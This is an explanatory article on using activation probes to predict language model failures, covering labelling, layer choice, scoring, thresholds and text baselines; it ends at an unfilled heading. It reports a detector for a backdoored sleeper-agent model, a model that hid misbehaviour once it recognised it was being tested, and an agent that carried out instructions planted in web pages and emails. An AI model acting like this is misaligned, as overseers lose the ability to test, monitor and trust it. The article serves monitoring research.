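# Predicting language model failures from internal activations without explaining the mechanism

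## What does it mean to predict a model's behaviour from its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece through a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. Users don't see these numbers, but whoever runs the model can record them. Researchers have found that fairly simple statistical tools can detect signs of failure in them, such as signs of an invented fact, an answer slanted towards what the user seems to want, or a response that gets stuck repeating itself. These tools can work even when nobody knows how the model comes to fail, but people disagree about how much to trust their predictions without that knowledge.

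### What a model computes while it runs

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. At this stage, the vector for "bat" represents both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, later processing can remove the animal meaning.

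That processing happens in layers, one after another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that researchers often use, has 32 of them. Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, which is how "baseball" comes to affect "bat". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

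h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ. After layer 20, it is the token's original vector plus everything that twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs have added. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, so a 500-token response from a 32-layer model has 16,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

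After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

The model must compute these activations to produce a token, so most of the computation needed for monitoring them is already done, which makes them attractive to monitor. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property or behaviour from activations, can read them during generation without an extra run of the model. But a customer who can use a model only through a company's chat window has no access to its activations.

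### Errors, biases and off-distribution outputs

Suppose someone asks a model when an obscure railway station opened. Its answer is "1887", with no hedge, but the station opened in 1902. A wrong or invented answer like this is an error.

An answer is biased when it is swayed by something that should not matter. Suppose a student pastes in a multiple-choice question and adds "I'm fairly sure it's B". The model picks B, although it picks C, the right answer, when the remark is left out. Nobody could tell this bias from an ordinary mistake without running the question both with and without the remark.

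An off-distribution output is one unlike those the model normally produces, or one produced in response to inputs unlike those the model was checked on. The repetition loop is a good example because it is easy to recognise. For instance, a model working out a square root to many decimal places starts repeating the same run of digits and continues until it hits its length limit. A loop also begins at a specific token, so we can check whether an alarm came before or after the failure began.

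Loops are rare in ordinary use but easy to provoke. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 tasks that tend to provoke them, including long division, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. Among models from 2025 and earlier, the looping rate on these tasks ranged from 4.7% of responses for Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode to 62% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The comparison between commercial and open models is rough because only the commercial ones ran on their default settings. On two established tests, covering competition mathematics and graduate-level knowledge, no model looped in more than 10% of its responses, and many never looped.

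The labels needed to train a probe depend on the behaviour. Labelling errors requires checking the output against the facts, labelling biases requires paired prompts, and labelling loops usually requires only the text itself. An anomaly detector needs neither these labels nor examples of the failure, because it flags activations unlike those recorded during trusted behaviour.

### Reading, predicting and explaining

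An engineer can use a vibration sensor on a water pump's casing to read how fast the shaft is turning. The engineer can also predict a breakdown by comparing the signal with records from pumps that later seized. If a certain rumble tends to come about a week before a pump seizes, the engineer can order a new bearing without knowing what causes the rumble. Explaining the breakdown means taking the pump apart, finding a crack, and showing how the crack produces both the rumble and the breakdown.

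Reading a language model's activations means showing that some property, such as the language of a sentence or whether a claim is true, can be recovered from them. Predicting means estimating what the model will do. Explaining means finding the mechanism, the steps inside the model that cause the behaviour. People who work with probes easily confuse these aims, partly because the same small classifier can be used for the first two. Success at one is weaker evidence of success at the others than it seems.

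Barez and colleagues give the standard warning that an activation can hold information that no later layer uses, left over from earlier processing. One way to check is to erase the direction that a probe has found and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on that information, although erasure can damage other things too. The model may still use the information even if the output stays the same, because it may carry a second copy elsewhere.

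An accurate reading of the activations can also lead to a wrong prediction. The same survey cites a 2025 study by Simhi and colleagues that found that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. If a probe read the correct answer from the activations in such a case, a prediction that the model would give that answer would be wrong.

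A signal that merely correlates with a failure is enough to predict it, as long as the correlation holds. Most of the worry about activation monitors, the probes and anomaly detectors that run alongside a deployed model and raise alarms, is that the correlation might not hold.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires much more than predicting it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Researchers often express the result as a circuit, a description of specific components and the connections between them. In 2022 one team found a circuit for a simple grammatical task, identifying which of two people named in a sentence is on the receiving end of an action. The circuit included more than two dozen attention heads (the units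 that make up an attention module), and the team did not try to explain the MLPs, according to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Most methods for finding circuits still explain a single output token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over a long response, such as inventing a biography, remains hard to explain.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. On this definition, prediction is one purpose of explanation, but a probe can predict some of a network's behaviour without explaining the mechanism.

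Unlike a pump's vibration, which is a by-product of pumping, a model's activations are the computation itself, so whatever leads the model to fail has to pass through them. In principle, a monitor that reads them has access to all the relevant information. But the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the activations determine only the probability of each token. Before a response begins, the best possible forecast may be something like "70% likely to be wrong".

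### How to score a monitor

A monitor scores each response or token, and a higher score means failure looks more likely. Here are invented scores for nine responses, four of which failed.

| Response | Outcome | Score | Alarm at threshold 0.5 | Alarm at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | failure | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| C | normal | 0.74 | yes | no |
| D | failure | 0.66 | yes | no |
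| E | normal | 0.48 | no | no |
| F | normal | 0.35 | no | no |
| G | failure | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | normal | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | normal | 0.09 | no | no |

The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. At 0.5, it flags A, B, C and D. These include one of the five normal responses, so the false positive rate, the share of normal responses that raise an alarm, is 20%. It misses G, one of the four failures, so the false negative rate, the share of failures that raise no alarm, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but also misses D, which increases the false negative rate to 50%. Catching G would require lowering the threshold to 0.3, which would raise alarms on three of the five normal responses.

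AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen normal response, so it doesn't require a fixed threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four failures and five normal responses make 20 pairs. Failures A and B score above all five normal responses, D above four and G above two, so the failure scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs and the AUROC is 0.80.

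Because failures are rare, a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 20 of 1,000 responses are failures, a monitor with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 25% catches 15 failures and raises 49 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four is real. Accuracy is a worse guide, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 98% of these responses. De Negri and colleagues therefore first decide how many false alarms they will accept, 5% of healthy responses in their main results, then set the threshold on one set of data and keep it fixed for the test.

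### From thermometer to alarm

Probes were first used to study networks rather than to predict their failures. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a simple classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and trained it to identify the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, and made sure that measuring did not affect the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

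Their explanation was that the layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, but it can make that information easier to use. Similarly, an image file printed as raw code contains the same information as the photograph of a lion, but a person can easily recognise the lion only in the photograph.

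They also used probes to find a fault in an excessively deep network, which had 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. The network trained without trouble, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half. Another result in the same paper is more relevant to monitoring. Probes on the random early layers of a network for recognising handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training, so a probe's success there could not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

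Language researchers were doing similar work from about 2015, using probes to test whether they could predict a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length from a layer's activations. Turning such a probe into a monitor mostly requires changing the label from a property of the input to something the model is doing or is about to do.

A simple detector can be enough to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. In a 2024 result described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a sign that the year was 2024. They recorded activations for a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. Scoring new prompts along this direction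 identified the triggered ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build the detector included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the result may depend heavily on how this model was trained, and failures that were not deliberately trained into a model might be harder to detect.

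Researchers have since trained probes for deception, for conversations in which a lot is at stake, for invented names and for repetition loops.

### The dispute

Some researchers think they can make useful predictions about a model before they can explain it, and perhaps without ever explaining it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, announced a turn away from complete reverse engineering and advised starting with the simplest methods, such as probing. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without anything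 close to a full account of how the model worked. The audit supports the claim about prediction only indirectly, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour rather than predicting it.

Gao disagrees, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people who do not know why a method works cannot know when it will stop working, much as a programmer who fixes a bug by changing settings at random does not know what will bring it back. Barez and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine more closely, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

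The disagreement is mostly about inputs that nobody has tested. A probe's AUROC of 0.99 was measured on particular data, and the signal it detects there may not accompany the failure elsewhere. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states that it is about to lie. Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

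## How is a probe built and how does it turn activations into an alarm?

Building a probe starts with deciding exactly which behaviour to detect and collecting examples with and without it. If a lie detector responds only to announced lies, its training examples probably included too many of them. An engineer runs the model on the examples without changing its weights, records the activations, and fits a small classifier to them. The engineer then uses examples held out from training to choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

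### Choosing and labelling examples

One way to build a probe is to use pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for Llama-3.1-8B this way. For deception, they used each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after an instruction describing it as deceptive. Both versions contain the same unfinished reply from the assistant, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so any difference in the activations over those words must come from the instruction.

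The examples without the behaviour need as much care as those with it. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, and a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify these. But they didn't score these examples separately, so agreement may still explain part of the probes' success.

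If no suitable data exist, another language model can write them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples for detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone and threw out examples that it could sort by words like "minor" or "trivial". They also discarded ambiguous cases from both the training and test data, so their published scores leave out the conversations that are probably hardest to classify.

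A label can cover a whole conversation or part of it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split conversations into chunks and label each one, so that a harmful request and the refusal after it got different labels. Probes trained on these chunk labels were better at locating the harm within a conversation, while probes trained with one label per conversation were better at identifying which conversations contained any.

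### Which activations to record

McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month and trained each probe in at most two hours on one GPU. Most projects still record activations from only some layers and tokens.

The usual rule of thumb is to probe a layer near the middle of the model. Researchers can also train a probe on every layer and compare them by cross-validation. They split the training examples into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way. Bajwa and Poesio ended up with layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations, and they suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. A probe can also read several layers at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++*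 (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with weapons of mass destruction performed worse as they read fewer layers.

Picking the layer that does best on the test data makes a probe look better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports results from the best of 29 layers and warns that an advantage of a couple of percentage points could come from the selection alone.

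The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations to predict its next move as it reasoned through small mazes. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. But at every layer, the probes did 12 to 16 percentage points better on tokens chosen by a method that needs no labels than on random tokens. The method estimates which words the model is close to producing at each token, and picks the tokens where direction words such as "left" and "up" are most likely. The pattern remained after the researchers removed direction words and their neighbours, which suggests that the method doesn't just find places where the model has written "left".

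The last token of the prompt is the natural choice for a forecast made before the response begins, because its activation can draw on everything before it. To catch a failure during the response, the probe has to read the response. Some tokens may also need to be left out. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the instruction from their deception data because it contained the word "deceptive", which would have made the task trivial. They also dropped formatting markers from their high-stakes data, because these made up 53% of the tokens, were the same in every example and diluted the average.

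### Turning an activation into a score

The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

A function called the sigmoid turns the score s into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (0.8, 1.2, 0.4), the weights are (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and the bias is −0.4. The score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. A score of 0 would give 0.5. A probe for one layer of Llama-3.3-70B does the same calculation with 8,192 numbers.

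The weights come from minimising the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes. If y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a normal case, the loss for one example is:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the example above is a failure, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If it is a normal case, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training reduces the loss by changing each weight in proportion to (y − p) times the corresponding number in the activation. For a failure, y − p is 0.27, so one step of size 1 adds 0.27 × (0.8, 1.2, 0.4) to the weights and 0.27 to the bias. The score for this activation rises from 1.0 to 1.87 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.87. Training repeats these steps over all the examples until the total loss stops falling.

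An activation often contains more numbers than there are training examples. When it does, a linear probe can usually separate the two groups perfectly, however the examples are labeled. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested 148 concepts and found perfect separation on the training data for all of them. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence that a probe works. Engineers limit the problem by penalizing large weights or by compressing the activations first. Kazei, for example, reduces 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe.

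MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper-agent detector used a simpler method, which needs no gradual training. It subtracts one group's average activation from the other's:

θ = μ(failure) − μ(normal)

A new activation's score is the sum of its numbers weighted by θ. If the averages are (1.0, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), then θ is (0.8, −0.2, 0.4), and the activation from before scores 0.64 − 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.56. The midpoint of the two averages scores 0.46, so this activation falls on the failure side.

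This difference-of-means method works well with matched pairs because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. With unmatched data, it also picks up any other average difference between the groups. In Kazei's data, the questions that a small model refused differed in topic and recency from those it answered wrongly. The method picked up these differences too, and the resulting direction was 63 degrees away from the one the fitted probe found.

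Which method works better depends on the test. On test data unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's fitted probes did better for high-stakes conversations, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.74, and on one of two deception tests. The difference of means was best on the other deception test and for sycophancy.

### When a nonlinear probe helps

A linear probe cannot detect failures that depend on certain combinations of features. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes whether the user's claim is true, and another encodes whether the model is about to agree with it. The model will be wrong if it agrees with a false claim or disagrees with a true one, and no weighted sum of the two features can flag both errors without also flagging a correct answer. A multilayer perceptron can flag only the errors, because it first computes several intermediate values and sets the negative ones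 to zero before combining them. But if the model already represents the fact that its answer is wrong along a separate direction, a linear probe is enough.

In the maze study, the nonlinear probe predicted the next move with 86% accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B, against 80% for the linear one. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 63% and 51%. However, nonlinear probes are at greater risk of memorising the training data, and their results depend more on the random starting weights. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on validation data, but this helped much less than choosing a better probe design.

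### How many examples are enough

Examples of real failures may be scarce even when examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using only as many negatives as positives. With 50 to 150 positives, this gain almost disappeared.

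They also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam messages. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to fit the style of the generated messages. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so these numbers are probably close to a best case.

Harder distinctions need more labelled examples. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions went from 58.7% accuracy with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyber misuse was still improving at about a million labelled chunks, possibly because legitimate security work is often hard to tell apart from an attack. A few examples from the setting where the monitor will run can help a lot, and McKenzie and colleagues saw an improvement from adding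 only 32.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe applied to every token produces hundreds or thousands of scores for one response. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the alarm threshold is 0. The probe gives a score of +5 to ten consecutive tokens in the middle, where the failure happens, and −3 to the other 990.

The mean is (990 × −3 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = −2.92, which raises no alarm even though the probe detected the failure on every token where it occurred. The highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens is +5, well above the threshold.

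The table compares this case with a false alarm, in which a single stray token in an otherwise normal response scores +5.

| Rule | What it computes | Ten tokens at +5 | One stray token at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average of all scores | −2.92 | −2.99 |
| Maximum | the highest single score | +5 | +5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average over ten consecutive tokens | +5 | −2.2 |
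| Exponential moving average | the highest value of a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token | +4.99 | +1.0 |
| Attention weighting | an average in which high-scoring tokens count 60 times as much | +0.02 | −2.55 |

The maximum catches the failure but also raises the false alarm. The exponential moving average updates after each token by the rule e(t) = αs(t) + (1 − α)e(t−1). With α = 0.5, the value in the table, one stray token lifts the average from −3 to +1. A smaller α would prevent this, but the average would take longer to respond to a real failure. The rolling mean gets both cases right because the window happens to be as long as the failure. If the ten high-scoring tokens were spread through the response, the rolling mean would miss them.

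An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two lists of weights, one that determines how much each token matters and one that determines its score:

verdict = Σ exp(q·a(t)) × (v·a(t)) / Σ exp(q·a(t))

Here q·a(t) is the sum of token t's activation values weighted by q, and v·a(t) is the same sum weighted by v. In the example, each of the ten tokens must count about 60 times as much as an ordinary token to bring the verdict up to 0. In a response of 100,000 tokens, each of the ten would have to count about 6,000 times as much. An attention probe trained on short texts may therefore fail on long ones, although it recognises the same tokens. Kramár and colleagues addressed this by computing the attention-weighted average within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. In their tests on Gemini, a linear probe that used the plain mean missed 99% of the attacks hidden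 in very long prompts, while one design based on maximums raised alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts.

A recurrent probe carries a small set of numbers, called its state, from token to token and computes its score from them. Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe uses a design called minGRU, which works like a moving average whose α changes with each token. The probe can learn to retain information from an earlier request through a long stretch of routine output, and to replace it when something important appears.

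The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, and McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the rules that use every token: attention weighting, the mean, and an average that gives high scores more weight. Using only the last token consistently gave poor results. On Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word.

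The rule also affects training. If every token in a harmful conversation is labelled "harmful", the loss penalises the probe for giving a low score to the opening "hello". *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore gives more weight to the loss on the tokens that currently score highest, and averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. The combination worked better than either change alone.

### Setting the threshold and running the monitor

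Once the probe and the rule are fixed, engineers run them on held-out data and choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions, which look like attacks, less weight than missed attacks.

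A threshold that seems strict can still produce many false alarms if the monitor makes many checks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of harmless conversations that trigger any alarm.

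The held-out data must also contain enough normal cases. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal cases. The chance that this threshold has a true false positive rate above 5% is at most 0.95^m. The engineer therefore needs at least 59 normal cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, and even then the threshold may be too high to catch any failures.

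Gao found this with a probe on a small agent that read web pages, emails and other tool results containing planted instructions. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. This can happen if, for example, 6% of normal cases score higher than every failure and the other 94% score lower. The AUROC is then 0.94, but any threshold with a false positive rate of 5% lies above all the failures. With 38 failures, Gao's test was smaller than planned, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is.

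In live use, the monitor reads the activation from the chosen layer as the model processes each token, updates the overall score and compares it with the threshold. An alarm can stop the response or send it to a text monitor or a person for review. Whether an alarm is raised can depend on when the high-scoring tokens occur. If the ten high-scoring tokens in the example came right after the first ten, the running mean at token 20 would be +1, so even the mean would raise an alarm before the later tokens pulled it down.

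### Does the probe read the model or the words?

A probe might succeed because the model has computed something relevant to the failure, or because the activations also contain traces of the words and the probe has learned the task from those. Researchers studying grammar encountered this problem first.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test of how much a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving every word a random label, so that every "cat" might count as an adverb. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success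 on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten reduced its control score to 80.6% while barely lowering its score on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a plain lookup table would solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read activations from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the model as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

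A common control today is to shuffle the labels among the training examples. The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* scored 63.6% on new texts when trained on the real labels and 10.6% when trained on shuffled ones, close to the 10% expected by chance. This rules out a flaw in the test that would let any probe score well, but the probe may still be picking up on the words in the text. To check for that, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone.

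The usual text-only baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight, and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tries pairs of words, short runs of letters, and prompt length, and compares the probe with the best baseline. On the emotion task, TF-IDF reached 54.6%, so the model's processing added only nine points over word counts.

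How much a probe improves on a text baseline varies a lot with the behaviour. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from the response came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for one model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a larger gap for telling positive from negative reviews and comments. The probe scored 0.97 and word counts scored 0.83, because word counts cannot handle phrases like "not bad". In *Why2Speak*, probes beat the text baseline modestly before the model had reasoned about its decision, and by much more afterwards.

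The baseline also needs enough training data, because a probe can easily look impressive beside a text classifier trained on too little. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of a word-count classifier for detecting toxic text rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000.

Gao notes that a model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the full text and the model could recompute them. In principle, an ideal reader of the text could therefore do at least as well as any probe. Even if a probe does much better than word counts, that does not mean the activations contain information missing from the text.

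Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much a monitor's performance depends on reading the original run, in which the behaviour occurred. They asked models questions with two possible answers and added either a user's hint or a planted instruction. Their monitors, small trainable additions to the model itself, had to detect whether the hint or instruction had changed the answer. Some monitors read the original run, while others read a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the prompt, put the whole exchange into a single message, or added an instruction at the start.

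With Qwen3-14B, the monitor that read the original run had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for those that read the same words in a different format and 0.88 for the one that read a paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks, reading the original run improved AUROC over the best replay by at most 0.014. The gap between the model's own scores for its two possible answers, a much simpler signal, reached 0.92 to 0.96 by itself. Reading the original run could help noticeably more on prompts where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour, which is where a replay is least likely to reproduce what happened.

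## Can wrong answers and refusals be predicted before the model writes anything?

After a model reads a prompt and before it writes anything, a probe can use the model's activations to forecast whether it will refuse or answer wrongly. If the forecast is reliable, the software can skip a long explanation whose conclusion is already clear, look up documents before the model answers from memory, or pass the question to a stronger model. Probes can forecast some refusals with high accuracy. They usually predict wrong answers better than chance, often by a good margin, but still miss many.

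### Predicting the model's own answer

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a model's activations on a prompt can be used to predict what it will do many tokens later. They had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before each answer. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or break it down, the model writes two sentences about osteoclasts and then picks option B. Ashok and May trained a linear probe on the layer 18 activations at the last prompt token, before the explanation began, to predict which option the model would pick.

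Each label was the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. A script can collect these labels by running the model and recording its output, so nobody has to check whether the answers are correct. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough.

The probes beat guessing on all eight multiple-choice datasets, but by very different margins. They predicted the model's answer 88% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, and did much worse on medical exam questions. Accuracy also depended on which token the probe read. On one dataset, it was close to random for tokens in the first quarter of the question and jumped at the last few tokens, as expected, since the model can't choose between options it hasn't yet processed.

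### Answering only when confident

A probe that is right 75% of the time is too unreliable to replace the model, but it may be right much more often on the prompts where it is most confident. Conformal calibration uses held-out labelled examples to decide how confident a prediction must be before the system relies on it. Ashok and May looked for the lowest confidence threshold for which at least 90% of the held-out predictions that reached it were right. If the probe's highest probability for a new prompt reaches the threshold, the system returns the probe's prediction. Otherwise it defers, and the model writes its explanation and answer as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the system always defers.

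Here is an invented example with 200 held-out prompts and two possible outcomes, "refuses" and "answers".

| Threshold | Prompts at or above it | Correct predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 130 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 104 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The lowest threshold that passes is 0.8. The system predicts a refusal if the probe gives a new prompt an 86% chance of refusal, but defers if the probe gives it 74%. Out of 1,000 similar prompts, the system would predict the outcome for about 400 and get roughly 35 of them wrong.

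Standard conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time, as long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Ashok and May describe this method but use a simpler rule, to which the guarantee doesn't directly apply. They choose the threshold because it did well on the held-out examples, so it may do a little worse on new ones. The 73 correct predictions out of 80 in the example above are also quite compatible with a true rate of 85%.

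The calibrated probes were tested on 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. Whenever the probe was confident, one pass over the prompt replaced generating the whole explanation. This cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on one dataset. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average, and the largest drop on any dataset was just under 1.4 points.

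A shortcut can improve accuracy because the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model gets wrong. If there are only two possible answers, a probe that fails to predict the model's wrong answer returns the right one.

The 65% saving is relative to a model that always writes an explanation before answering. For an easy task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, asking the model to answer immediately would also save most of the tokens, so the figure probably overstates what a probe adds on such tasks.

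### Refusals and format failures

To study refusals, Ashok and May used KnownUnknown and SelfAware, which mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and WildJailbreak, which mixes malicious and harmless requests. They instructed the model to decline unanswerable questions and malicious requests. The probe made confident predictions for over 15% of the prompts in KnownUnknown, 44% in SelfAware and 83% in WildJailbreak, and more than 90% of these predictions were right on each dataset.

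These percentages include confident predictions that the model would comply, so they don't measure the share of refusals the probe caught. Malicious requests may also be easy to recognise from their wording, which could explain the high figure for WildJailbreak. Ashok and May report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the text.

Format failures were harder to predict. The model had to answer either in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured format that software can read. With JSON, the probe made a prediction on a little over 8% of prompts in two datasets and on none in the third. Those predictions were right as little as 84% of the time, below the 90% target. The probe did even worse at predicting low-confidence answers, typically making a prediction on only about 4% of prompts.

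The signal that predicts wrong answers also seems to be related to "I don't know" replies. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used difference of means to find a direction in a model's activations that separates trivia questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions scored even lower along the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. The direction may therefore track something like the model's confidence, with "I don't know" appearing only when confidence is very low.

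### Predicting success in mathematics and code

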